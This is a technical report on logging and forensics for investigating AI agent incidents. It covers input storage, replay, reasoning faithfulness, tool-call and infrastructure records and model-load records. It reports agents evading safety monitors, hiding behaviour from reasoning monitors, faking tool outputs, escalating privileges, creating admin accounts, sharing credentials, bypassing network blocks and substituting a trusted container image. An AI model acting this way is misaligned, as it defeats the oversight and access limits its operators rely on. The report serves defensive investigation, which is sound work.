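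If a team can log only one version of the input, tianpan.co advises keeping the one that reached the model. That is the right choice if there isn't enough storage for both, but keeping both is useful because comparing them shows what the harness dropped. The model server is the best place to record the final input, since the harness may not hold all of it.

Even the final text doesn't always show exactly which tokens the model processed. A model processes tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and software can sometimes split the same text into tokens in more than one way. A record should therefore include either the token numbers or the exact version of the software that produced them.

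### Storing every input without storing it whole

Exact inputs look expensive because each one repeats most of the one before. Take a session of 200 turns in which every turn adds 1,000 tokens. The first input has 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 200,000, so the total is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 1,000 × (200 × 201) / 2 = 20.1 million tokens.

The additions alone come to 200,000 tokens, about a hundredth as much. The gap widens with session length. A session of 400 turns would need 80.2 million tokens for whole inputs and 400,000 for the additions. This is why many teams log only what each turn added. But the additions reproduce the input only as long as the harness does nothing except append, and in a long session it is likely to do something else.

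A lab can avoid the choice by storing each distinct piece of text once, under its digest, and keeping an ordered list of digests for every turn. To recover the input at turn 120, an investigator reads the list for that turn, fetches the pieces and joins them in order. At about four bytes per token and 32 bytes per digest, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Text stored | Digests stored | Size | Exact after shortening? |
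|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input whole | 20.1 million tokens | None | 80 MB | Yes |
| Additions only | 200,000 tokens | None | 0.8 MB | No |
| Pieces once, with a list per turn | 200,000 tokens | 20,100 | 1.4 MB | Yes |

Now suppose the harness replaces the oldest 140 pieces with a 2,000-token summary at turn 150. The list for that turn has eleven digests, one for the summary and ten for the remaining pieces. The lab stores about 8 KB of new text and keeps the 140 original pieces because earlier lists still refer to them. An investigator can then see both the context the model received at turn 150 and the text that the summary replaced.

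The savings are larger across sessions. If a million sessions begin with the same 10,000 tokens of system prompt and tool descriptions, the lab stores 40 KB of text instead of 40 GB. Evaluations benefit most, since a lab may run the same task thousands of times.

The input lists also let investigators trace text from one agent to another. If an agent writes a note that five others later read, the note's digest appears in the input lists of all five. This works only if the harness stores the note as a separate piece and the agents read it whole, because a single changed character gives a different digest.

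Joining pieces can go wrong, for example if a later version of the software puts a different separator between them. To detect such errors, the lab can also save a digest of the complete input at each turn, which takes about 6 KB for 200 turns. If the rebuilt input has the same digest, it is almost certainly identical to the original. Sharing pieces between sessions also means that damage to one widely used piece affects every session that refers to it, and it makes deleting one person's data from the store harder.

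### What replay can establish

Replay means giving a model its recorded input again, with the same weights and settings, to see what it does. The same input can produce different outputs for ordinary reasons, so a different output doesn't by itself show that something in the record was wrong.

The same input can produce different outputs, mainly because the software chooses tokens at random by design. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one using those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. A saved random seed lets the lab repeat the draws, provided that the model produces the same probabilities again.

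Replaying a session with the same prompt and settings may not produce the same output, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model performs an enormous number of additions, and servers process requests from many users in groups whose size can affect the order. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice. A replay on a quiet server can therefore diverge from a session that ran on a busy one, even at temperature zero.

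Engineers can write model-serving software that adds numbers in a fixed order regardless of the group, but it is usually slower. A lab might reasonably use it for investigations but not for everyday work. Replays would then match each other, but not necessarily a session that ran on the faster software.

Even if investigators can't repeat a session exactly, they can measure how often an action occurs across replays. If 30 of 200 replays from the same point delete `runs_old`, the input is enough to produce the deletion about 15% of the time. If none of them do, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so failing to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that it did not happen as recorded. Comparing replays with and without part of the input is more informative. If removing one sentence reduces the deletions from 30 to 2, that sentence contributed to them.

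Investigators can also check the recorded output without generating a new one. They run the model on the recorded input and output together and compute the probability it assigns to each output token. A passage with extremely low probabilities suggests that the weights or settings were different, or that something other than the model wrote the text. This check might expose a clumsy insertion by the harness, but it would miss a forged sentence in the model's usual style.

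A lab that keeps the exact input and the weights can recompute and examine a model's internal state long afterwards, without having stored that state. Anthropic planned to do this in its investigation of the July incidents. Replay becomes less reliable as it goes on. The lab can supply saved tool results as long as the model makes the same tool calls, but once the model makes a new call, someone has to simulate the result.

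### What recorded reasoning can and cannot show

A model's reasoning can reveal a decision that its results don't show. In one experiment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to getting around safety monitoring. It decided to refine existing methods instead of looking for new ones, and recorded this in a notebook that the agents shared. Other agents read the note and did the same. The automated scores looked normal throughout, and staff took three days to notice the slow progress and open the notebook. The reasoning showed where the change began and the notebook showed how it spread, so a lab would need both records to reconstruct the incident.

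A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its answer (Turpin and colleagues, 2023, cited by Ezell and colleagues). An explicit plan to cheat in a transcript still gives investigators good grounds for thinking that the cheating was deliberate. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence, and does not rule out deliberate cheating.

Training can make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. Labs therefore try to keep a model's reasoning from affecting its training rewards, but Anthropic found that it had repeatedly failed to do so. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post that quotes the company's report at length, gives the estimated share of affected training episodes, which ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to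 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic believes that this made Mythos Preview's reasoning considerably less useful for monitoring, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. Mythos Preview was also better than earlier models at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. It was much more capable than those models, so the exposure may not explain the whole difference.

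An investigator needs to know how a lab trained a model before deciding how far to trust the model's reasoning. Transcripts from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may seem equally frank, but the training records give more reason to doubt the one from Mythos Preview. A lab can make this easy to check by linking each session's model version to a note of any known exposure. Investigators do best to treat the reasoning as a hypothesis, which they can test by changing the supposed cause in a replay.

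### Which sessions to record

Labs often describe how much of their models' activity they monitor, but this can differ from how much they record. By thezvi's account, one of Anthropic's monitors reviews a 25% sample of potentially impactful tool calls from its most common coding harnesses. Some other internal traffic that uses tools is sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic leaves some non-coding use out of this monitoring but logs most of it. Sampling is a reasonable way to limit review work, because staff can return to an unreviewed session if something goes wrong, as long as it was recorded.

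Evaluations were the weak point in the July incidents. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. When an outside partner runs a test in its own harness, the lab may have only the model's inputs and outputs, while the partner has the other records. Anthropic now asks partners to follow a list of practices on isolation, advance testing, clear limits and live monitoring. The published list does not include keeping records, but a lab could add that requirement to the same agreement.

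Outsiders will also ask which sessions a search covered. US Representative Casar's office published a follow-up letter to Anthropic that lists questions the company had not fully answered. The questions cover the prompts Anthropic gave the models, what the reasoning shows, and the time period, models and evaluation types behind the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. If every session record includes the date, model and evaluation type, staff can answer the last question with a database query.

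Internal use needs the same logging as testing. The unintended actions that Anthropic described in October occurred in both. thezvi recounts another case, in which an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring because of old instructions. One agent deleted many jobs belonging to other people, probably by accident. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* attributes the uncertainty about the agent's intent to missing logs, but thezvi does not mention this. In any case, inherited settings should not be able to turn off a subagent's logging.

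During training, the weights change continually, so each session record also needs the training step. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and undid three days of training. To decide how much training to undo, a lab has to find out when such a behavior began, and searching dated transcripts is much easier than testing one saved checkpoint after another.

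Contractors are easy to overlook because they reach the models through separate platforms. Anthropic disclosed a serious failure of this kind in its *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers it uses to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not protect the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

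The cause was a single setting, intended only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic. Anthropic wrote in its report that such traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The Next Web reports that the classifiers did not run, in which case there would have been no flagged traffic to record. Either way, staff had no verdicts to search. In its previous risk report, published in February while the gap was open, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

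The raw transcripts survived, however, so Anthropic could examine the traffic afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. This turned up 1,197 high-risk transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to try to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the contractors' 378. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

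This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the 378. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a role that involved asking for harmful answers would have made their misuse hard to spot. The sample of 30 was clean, but up to about 34 of the 378 could still be real misuse. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with scanning 133 million exchanges. The scan also covered only what people wrote, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

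If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, transcripts of all 133 million would take up about half a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive. Since finding the gap, Anthropic considers it more likely that it has similar problems it does not know about. It plans to collect logs for all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for problems.

A lab with centralised logs will not notice that a platform has stopped sending records unless it checks for them. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends separating recording from the switch that controls blocking, and regularly sending a test request that the classifiers should catch. If Anthropic had sent one through its contractor platforms every day and checked for the log entry, it could have found the fault in May 2025.

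## Recording tool calls and their effects

A transcript shows what the model requested and what text it got back, but it has no direct evidence of what happened in between, when a program carried out the call, often with the help of a remote server. That program, the network equipment and the receiving service can each record the same action. Agreement among their records supports the transcript, and the pattern of any disagreement often points to the cause.

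### One download, four records

Suppose an agent in a test container needs version 2.4.1 of an invented software package, `tablekit`. The container has no internet access, so it gets packages from a mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages. OpenAI designed its research containers to get packages this way. The agent runs an install command, and four systems record what happens:

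| | Transcript | Executor | Network gateway | Package mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Model asks for `tablekit` 2.4.1 and reads "Successfully installed" | Install command runs and ends without an error | Container connects to the mirror | Mirror sends `tablekit` 2.4.1 |
| Identifiers | Session 71, call 12 | Session 71, call 12, container 308 | Address 10.4.2.19, port 51544 | Address 10.4.2.19, port 51544, account `session-71` |
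| Start | 14:00:00.800 | 14:00:00.900 | 14:00:01.200 | 14:00:04.220 |
| End | 14:00:03.500 | 14:00:03.400 | 14:00:01.270 | 14:00:04.250 |
| Content | Text of the command and reply | Command, exit code, digest of the file on disk | 419,000 bytes received | File of 412,604 bytes and its digest |

The session and call numbers join the transcript to the executor's record. The executor and the gateway have no identifier in common, so investigators also need the container platform's record of which container had the address 10.4.2.19. Platforms reuse addresses, so that record has to include times. The address and port then link the gateway's entry to the mirror's. If the two digests match, the file on the container's disk is the one the mirror sent.

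The mirror's timestamp for sending the file is almost a second after the installation finished, which is impossible, so the mirror's clock was most likely fast. Other mismatches are more serious. For example, if the transcript shows a successful installation but the executor has no entry for it, either the executor lost the entry or the command never ran and the reply in the transcript is false. A matching request in the mirror's log would suggest that the command ran.

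An agent could also run a script that only prints "Successfully installed". The executor's record of the command and its output would then match the transcript, but the absence of both a network connection and an installed file would show that the installation was faked. A missing connection alone is weaker evidence, because the installer may have found the package in a local cache. Agents at OpenAI faked tool outputs in their transcripts, and separate records from the network and the package server would have let investigators check those outputs.

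The gateway might instead record a second connection, to an address that isn't in the transcript. The package itself may have made that connection, since many packages run their own code during installation.

Digests can also match when the image is wrong. According to OpenAI, agents got its package server to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. If another container had fetched that image, the server's digest and the executor's would have matched, because both would have described the agents' image. Comparing them with the digest from the trusted image's publisher would have revealed the substitution. OpenAI found no evidence that any container had fetched the agents' image, but this is reassuring only if the server recorded every download.

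### What a tool-call record should contain

For the deletion of `runs_old` in the disk-clearing session, a full record could look like this:

| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Name, and version or digest of its code | Shell tool 3.2 |
| Arguments | The exact text from the model, and what the executor ran | `rm -r runs_old`, run in `/shared/eval` |
| Credential | An identifier for the account and token | Project storage account, token 5521 |
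| Approval | The person or rule that allowed it, and the rule's version | "Allow all on shared storage", version 4 |
| Times | Start and end | 02:14:07.310 to 02:14:55.902 |
| Result | Full text, or its digest and where to find the text | Empty output |
| Error | Type and message, including timeouts | None |
| State changed | What the call created, altered or removed | 1,140 files removed |

The executor needs to store each call's arguments both as the model wrote them and as the executor ran them, because the written version may not show which files the call affected. For example, `rm -r runs_old` deletes a different directory depending on the shell's working directory, and a wildcard can match one file or thousands. The executor needs to store only an identifier for the credential, because anyone who can read the log could use the secret if it were stored there.

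A tool call that returns an error may still have taken effect. If a payment service takes the money but its reply gets lost, the executor records a timeout, and the agent may well pay again. Investigators would need the service's own records to see that there were two payments.

The "state changed" field is usually the hardest to fill. The executor receives confirmation that the deletion finished without an error, but no list of the deleted files. It could list the directory before and after each command, but this is slow on large storage and also picks up changes that others make in the meantime. If the storage server assigns a number to each change, the executor can copy that number into its record instead. This takes less work and lets investigators find the server's record of the change.

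The executor should write one record before each tool call and another afterwards. If it writes only afterwards, a command that crashes the machine may leave no trace. Investigators who find an opening record without a closing one can infer that the call may have started and that its outcome is unknown.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) gives another reason for the first record. A log entry written after an action cannot prove that a permission check came before it. The proposed format therefore requires an advance record whenever a policy blocks an action or refers it to a person. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, it also requires one before any action that changes something outside the agent. Each record has a field for whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action, but software that wrote the record late could still fill in "before". A separate log store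 that records when each entry arrives would make the timing harder to fake.

### The available formats

No settled standard covers all these fields. The closest to a common standard comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how software reports on its own operation. It records each operation as a span, which has a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool, with the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call and the type of any error. The arguments and results are optional, and software should omit them by default because they may be sensitive. With the default settings, a record of the incident with the lost checkpoints would show that a shell tool ran for 49 seconds without an error, but not what command it ran.

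For production systems where size or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the full text of model inputs and outputs separately and putting a reference to it in the span. The program that uploads this text should run even for spans that the system drops to save space. It may also change the text before the span records it, for example to remove passwords, but investigators then need to know what it removed.

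Monitoring products such as Honeycomb already support these conventions. According to Honeycomb's documentation, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code fills in many of the fields itself. But the format is still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. A search for the new name would miss older records, so each record should include the format version. The conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and still had no official release there on 21 August, according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*.

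Sharif's format has weaker standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. The IETF lists the first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission that is not in its publication process. The second version, from August, expires in February 2027, and others may cite it only as work in progress.

The format's main limitation for investigators is that it forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the audit records. Sharif illustrates it with six records of an agent making a £500 payment. They include the amount, as a cost estimate, but the payee could appear only inside a digest of the arguments. An investigator who suspects a particular payee can compute the digest and check for a match, but cannot read the name from the record. Short arguments are also easy to guess from their digests. The digest printed for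 the payment's arguments, presumably a placeholder, begins with the same 16 characters as the digest of the single character "2". Sharif allows a lab to keep the raw data in another system, linked by record number, and an investigation would certainly require this.

The third format is a sample log entry from *Clawed and Dangerous*, a survey of research on agent security. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer it as an illustration and warn that it is not ready for use. The entry records an agent reading one file, and links the call to the session, the step of the agent's plan, the permission token and the version of the policy that allowed it. It also labels the input as trusted and the output as limited to the agent's workspace.

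| Field | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool version | None | Optional | None |
| Arguments | Full text, off by default | Digest only | Full text and digest |
| Credential | None | Type only, such as "API key" | Permission token |
| Approval | None | Decision, rule, reasons for refusal | Decision, rule and its version |
| Times | Start and end | One time, optional duration | One time and duration |
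| Result | Full text, off by default | Digest, optional size | Digest and size |
| Error | Type | Code, message and category | Status only |
| State changed | None | None | A label, such as "none" |

The "state changed" label in the last column is less useful than it looks. Chen and colleagues also give a sample of the description a tool's publisher would supply, and it has the same field with the same value, "none". Software could copy the publisher's value into every log entry, even if the tool had just deleted something.

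A lab would do best to use OpenTelemetry's field names where they exist, because other software can read them, and to add its own fields for the credential, the approval, the tool version and the state that the call changed. It also has to turn on the recording of arguments and results. Research offers little help in judging whether the resulting records are good enough. None of the ten security benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reviewed measures how well a platform's records support an investigation.

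### Shared identifiers

The four records of the download are easy to join because the executor passed on the session and call numbers and because the mirror had a separate account for each session. An executor can also attach a call's identifier to the requests it sends so that the receiving service can log the identifier.

Code that the agent writes may leave the identifier out or copy one from another session. Investigators should therefore check any identifier the agent can set against something the agent does not normally control, such as the network address the platform assigned. When a request is encrypted, the gateway can record the addresses, the port, the times and the number of bytes, but not an identifier inside the request. If many containers share one outward address, the lab also has to keep the gateway's record of which container was using which port.

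Even with good identifiers, the connection between two calls can be hard to see. Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which hidden instructions lead a coding agent to read a file of passwords and send them to an outside address. The logs contain both calls, but each looks normal and nothing links them. If the lab keeps an ordered list of the text in each model input, investigators can see that the password file was in the input when the model generated the outgoing request. They can then search the request's arguments for the passwords, though a simple search could miss them if the agent had encoded them first.

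### Clocks

Identifiers show which records belong together, but putting them in order often depends on clocks. Sharif requires machines to synchronise their clocks over the network, raise an alert when one drifts by more than 100 milliseconds, and record the time source at the start of each session. Two clocks that drift in opposite directions can still differ by 200 milliseconds without triggering an alert, so their timestamps can't establish the order of events closer together than that. Busy agents can easily produce such events.

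Investigators can sometimes correct a clock afterwards. In the download, the gateway recorded the connection opening at t₁ and closing at t₄, and the mirror recorded the request at t₂ and its reply at t₃. If the messages took about as long in each direction, the mirror's clock was ahead by

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2 = (3.020 + 2.980) / 2 = 3.000 seconds.

The messages spent a total of 40 milliseconds in transit, so this estimate can be wrong by at most 20 milliseconds. Subtracting three seconds puts the mirror's work between 14:00:01.220 and 14:00:01.250, which is within the gateway's times, as expected. This correction requires start and end times from both systems, but METR and Redwood had transcripts with no times for individual actions.

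In Sharif's format, timestamps within a session must never go backwards, and a checker reports a failure if they do. This rule catches some crude forgeries, but it would also flag a genuine log from a machine whose fast clock was set back. A lab can avoid confusing the two by logging each clock correction and numbering the records in order.

Agents may also have a reason to change a timestamp. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to make a post on a local website show a particular update time. The website had no way to set that time, so the agent obtained administrator access to the machine and used it to change the time. A timestamp from a machine the agent can control therefore needs to be corroborated by a timestamp from a machine it can't control.

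### Whose action it was

A server's log normally identifies the account behind a request, which does not help much when many agents share one account. OpenAI had given its research containers a shared credential for the package server, and agents used it to set up their first message board in May. Investigators could not have told those agents apart by account name alone.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July. According to its timeline, the rebuilt server was issuing anonymous access tokens by 9 July. Log entries for an anonymous user are no better for identifying an agent than entries for a shared account. A better arrangement is for the lab to issue each session its own short-lived credential, record when it did so, and have the server refuse requests without one.

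Separate credentials help only if agents don't share them. In the July incident, agents posted credentials on the message board for others to use. If the agent in session 71 had done this, other agents' downloads would have appeared under session 71 in the mirror's log. The network addresses would reveal the sharing, because the requests would come from containers that the platform had never assigned to that session. A lab can check for such requests automatically, and finding one would be worth an alert even before anyone knows what the agents were doing.

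A valid credential also doesn't show whose authority an agent was using. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a chain from the person who makes a request, through the organisation that runs the agent, to the main agent, its subagents and finally the tool. An agent may use its own broad access to do something the person was not allowed to do, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Most agent logs would record such an action as an ordinary success. TinyFish similarly criticises OpenTelemetry's conventions for having fields for the agent's name and version but none for who authorised it to act.

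Each subagent's records should include the session number of the agent that started it, but this lets investigators trace back only one level. If subagents start further subagents, losing a single record in the middle disconnects everything below it from the original session, so each record should also include the original session's number. The software that starts the subagent should fill in both numbers, because an agent could leave them out or get them wrong.

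When an agent splits its work into parallel paths, Sharif requires each path to have its own session and the parent's record to refer to that session. But the format defines no field for the reference, so two programs could follow the rule and put the session number in different places. It also has no field for the link from a path's session back to its parent, which investigators need when they start from the damage and work back. Even one parent field may not be enough. *Authorization Architectures* points out that delegation can merge as well as branch, for example when two agents both hand work to a third.

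### Records from the surrounding infrastructure

A tool-call record covers only actions that pass through the executor. An agent that starts a background program or gains control of another machine can act without making another tool call, and the only evidence of what followed may be in the infrastructure. In OpenAI's account of the July incident, the alerts that led responders to investigate came from infrastructure monitoring, not from anyone reading transcripts.

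Records of outbound connections are the most basic of these. For each connection, the lab needs the container and process that opened it, the destination, the times, the amount of data, and whether the network allowed it. Records of blocked attempts are worth keeping too. On 9 July, an agent tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent then reached the internet by having the package server make requests for it. For those requests, a record of the container's connections would have shown only ordinary-looking traffic to an internal server, so shared servers also need outbound records, with a way to match each outgoing request to the incoming one that caused it.

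Changes to identities and permissions show how an agent got its access. The lab should record each new account, token and grant of rights, along with who made the change and from where. Unusual activity of this kind triggered the alert on 19 July. According to OpenAI, responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. These accounts would have been hard to tell from legitimate ones without a record of who had created each account.

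Labs run most containers with cluster software such as Kubernetes, which decides what runs on which machine. Anyone who controls this software can start new containers or open a route in from the internet, and its log of administrative requests may be the only record of those actions. At OpenAI, agents gained this control on 19 July and created load balancers, which pass on incoming traffic. These may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. Responders also shut down six pods (groups of containers) that models had created.

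Host process events are the most detailed and usually the most numerous. They record each program that starts on a machine, its command line, the program that started it, the account it runs under, and any gain in privileges. In the `tablekit` example, they would show that the installer had started a second program just before the unexplained connection. The sensors run on the machine they monitor, so an agent with full control of the machine can switch them off. The events are reliable only up to the moment an agent gains that control, and only if they had already been sent off the machine by then.

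In August 2026, OpenAI announced a common monitoring baseline for its research environments. It covers identity and access management, networking, and the control plane, the part of a system that administers the rest. OpenAI is also adding host sensors to detect privilege escalation and unusual behaviour, tripwires that should attract only intruders, and automated tests of whether its controls work. It is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning, aiming to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they are expected to pause the activity.

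The baseline covers the main gaps that the incident exposed, but OpenAI describes it as work in progress and presents it as a way to detect problems. The plan does not specify what each record will contain, how long OpenAI will keep it, or how staff will connect it to a model's session. If a sensor reports that a program in container 308 has gained administrator rights, for example, responders immediately need that connection to trace the container to session 71 and then to the agent that started the session.

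## Recording which model and files were loaded

After responders trace an action to a session, they need to know which model was running in it and whether the same model is running anywhere else. A session record usually includes a model name, such as `research-latest`, but a lab can reassign that name to different weights.

### Why a name does not identify a model

Teams commonly give a better checkpoint the previous one's name so that nobody has to change their scripts. Older session records then seem to refer to weights that did not exist when the sessions ran. Tags, the names engineers use to request container images, can also be reassigned to new images.

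One name can also cover several models. On 19 July, agents running a second internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server. According to OpenAI, this model came from the same family as the company's next model, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. A log that recorded only the family would not have shown which of the two models the agents were running.

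A model's behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the container image, the tokeniser (which converts text into tokens) and any adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model). In the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol ran without classifiers and with weaker safeguards than the commercial GPT-5.6. OpenAI later found that its production harness and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. Investigators who tested the commercial product would therefore learn little about how the agents in the incident were likely to behave.

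### What a load record contains

A load record describes one artefact load and identifies each artefact by its digest as well as its name. For the model in the disk-clearing session, it could look like this, with the digests cut to four characters:

| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Load number | A unique number for this load | 4471 |
| Artefacts | Name and digest of each file | `research-latest`: weights 7c1e, adapter a3d0, tokeniser 09bb, container image d412 |
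| Source | Where the machine read the files, including any cache | Central weight store |
| Destination | The machine that loaded them | infer-17 |
| Requester | The account that asked for the load | Evaluation scheduler |
| Authorisation | The person or rule that allowed it | "Research models on research servers", version 9 |
| Times | Loaded and unloaded | Monday 18:00 to Tuesday 09:00 |
| Sessions served | A link to every session that used this load | 412 sessions |

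The harness usually reads the system prompt separately for each session, so that digest belongs in the session record.

The machine should compute the digests from the bytes it reads into memory. If it copies them from a catalogue, the record shows only which files someone requested. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads it again to load it, someone could swap the file between the two reads.

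A long session may run on several machines, because the system can send each model call to whichever server is free. The simplest way to link sessions to loads is for the server to include the load number in its record of every call. Staff can then look up which loads a session used or which sessions used a load, and compare the number of sessions on the server with the number of transcripts in the log store.

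A load record without an unload time could mean that the model is still running or that the machine crashed. If each server regularly logged what it had in memory, investigators could tell which. During some kinds of training, servers receive new weights at short intervals without reading a file. The lab can log each of these updates as a load, recording only the training run and step, and compute digests only for the checkpoints it saves.

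### From one session to every other

`runs_old` was deleted at 02:14 on Tuesday. The server's record of the model call that led to the deletion has load number 4471, which maps to the weights with digest 7c1e. At 09:00 that morning, the team moved the name `research-latest` to new weights. An investigator who tested `research-latest` that afternoon would have tested the wrong model, and might have concluded from its good behaviour that the deletion was a fluke.

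A search for every load of 7c1e returns four:

| Load | Machine | Name used | Adapter | Source | Loaded | Unloaded | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | infer-17 | `research-latest` | a3d0 | Weight store | Mon 18:00 | Tue 09:00 | 412 |
| 4472 | infer-18 | `research-latest` | a3d0 | Weight store | Mon 18:02 | Tue 09:01 | 397 |
| 4480 | eval-04 | `candidate-b` | None | Weight store | Mon 20:15 | Mon 23:40 | 60 |
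| 4533 | dev-09 | `research-latest` | 5f2b | Local copy | Tue 10:30 | None | 8 |

Responders would deal with dev-09 first, because it still seems to be running the suspect weights. It loaded them from an old local copy after the name had moved to the new weights. A search by name would have missed the 60 sessions on eval-04 and included every session that ran on the new weights.

The 809 sessions on infer-17 and infer-18 used the same weights and adapter as the suspect session, so they are the best place to look for similar deletions. The 60 sessions on eval-04 ran without an adapter, so they might show whether the adapter was responsible. But a behaviour that occurs in one session in a hundred would more likely than not be absent from all 60.

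### The substituted image

The agents that replaced a trusted container image at OpenAI exploited an inconsistency in how the package server interpreted requests. The server read their request one way to decide where to download the image from and another way to decide where to store it in its cache, so it fetched the agents' image from an outside account and stored it under the name of a trusted image for CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agent behind the attack had been told to break into a machine. Its goal was for that machine to start from the replacement image, which would have let the agent run any command there. According to OpenAI, this could have happened automatically if its systems had created or restarted such a machine.

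Load records would probably have better supported OpenAI's statement that it had no evidence of any machine using the image. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not describe what its container software recorded at start-up. Records containing only the image's name would have looked the same whichever image had run. With digests computed at start-up, staff could have searched for the agents' image directly. Finding no match between 9 July and the day OpenAI cut its containers off from the server would have been good evidence that nothing ran it, provided that every machine had kept accurate records. That condition matters because on 9 July agents also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

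Load records would not have shown the substitution, because the agents changed the cache without starting a container from it. The comparison with the publisher's digest would have caught the substitution, but only if staff had made that comparison routinely. RAND's (2024) study of how to protect model weights recommends frequent comparisons of this kind for the software that guards the weights. Engineers can also request an image by digest instead of by tag, so that the container software rejects anything with different contents.

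### The checkpoint found six days late

The shutdown of the research model's family was reported complete by 23 July, but on 29 July staff found the low-traffic checkpoint it had missed. OpenAI does not explain why it was missed. A search of recent traffic can easily overlook a model that few people use, but load records include the model regardless of how much it is used. If the checkpoint's server wrote load records, a search on 23 July for loads with no unload time would probably have listed it.

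Staff would also have had to recognise it as a member of the family. Each checkpoint has its own digest, but the digest doesn't show which model the checkpoint came from, so the lab needs a separate lineage record of each checkpoint's parent, training run, step, training code and data. Even with both records, staff could have missed a copy that was in storage but not loaded. They would also have needed transcripts to find out whether the checkpoint had done anything harmful.

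A model's lineage helps investigators identify other models that may have the same fault and decide where to look for the cause. On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the research model. When it reviewed the training runs that had contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe infrastructure had become more common during at least one of them. It had also trained the model while agents could still use their first message board, which may help explain why they built another in July.

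A model's lineage record has to start with its original training. Google (2025) describes how one team may train a large model, a second team may fine-tune it, and an application may then use the result, with opportunities for tampering along the way. A record that starts with the fine-tuning would miss anything that went wrong earlier. The record should also list any model whose outputs were used as training data, because a model trained this way may share no weights with its teacher.

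### Computing digests of very large files

RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models took up terabytes of storage. At two gigabytes per second, a program would need more than eight minutes to compute the digest of a one-terabyte file, while an expensive server sat idle. Labs can avoid most of the delay by dividing the file into pieces, for example 1,000 pieces of one gigabyte each. Many processors compute the pieces' digests at the same time, and one of them then computes a digest of the list of those digests, which takes up only 32 KB. With 50 processors, the work would take about ten seconds if the storage could supply the data fast enough.

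Large models usually run across several machines, and each machine can check the pieces it loads without reading the rest. If a check fails, staff know which piece changed. But the final digest depends on the size and order of the pieces, so two programs could produce different digests for identical weights. The record therefore has to include the method used to compute the digest.

A digest identifies the exact bytes of a file. Engineers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster. The quantised model may behave almost identically to the original, but its digest is completely different. If a server quantises weights as it loads them, the load record needs the digest of the original file and the conversion settings. A second Internet-Draft by Sharif, on signing models, covers both full-precision and quantised weights.

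### What a signed manifest proves

A matching digest shows that two files are the same, but not that the lab approved either of them. To show approval, the lab can use a signed manifest, which lists every file in a model with its digest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. A program signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

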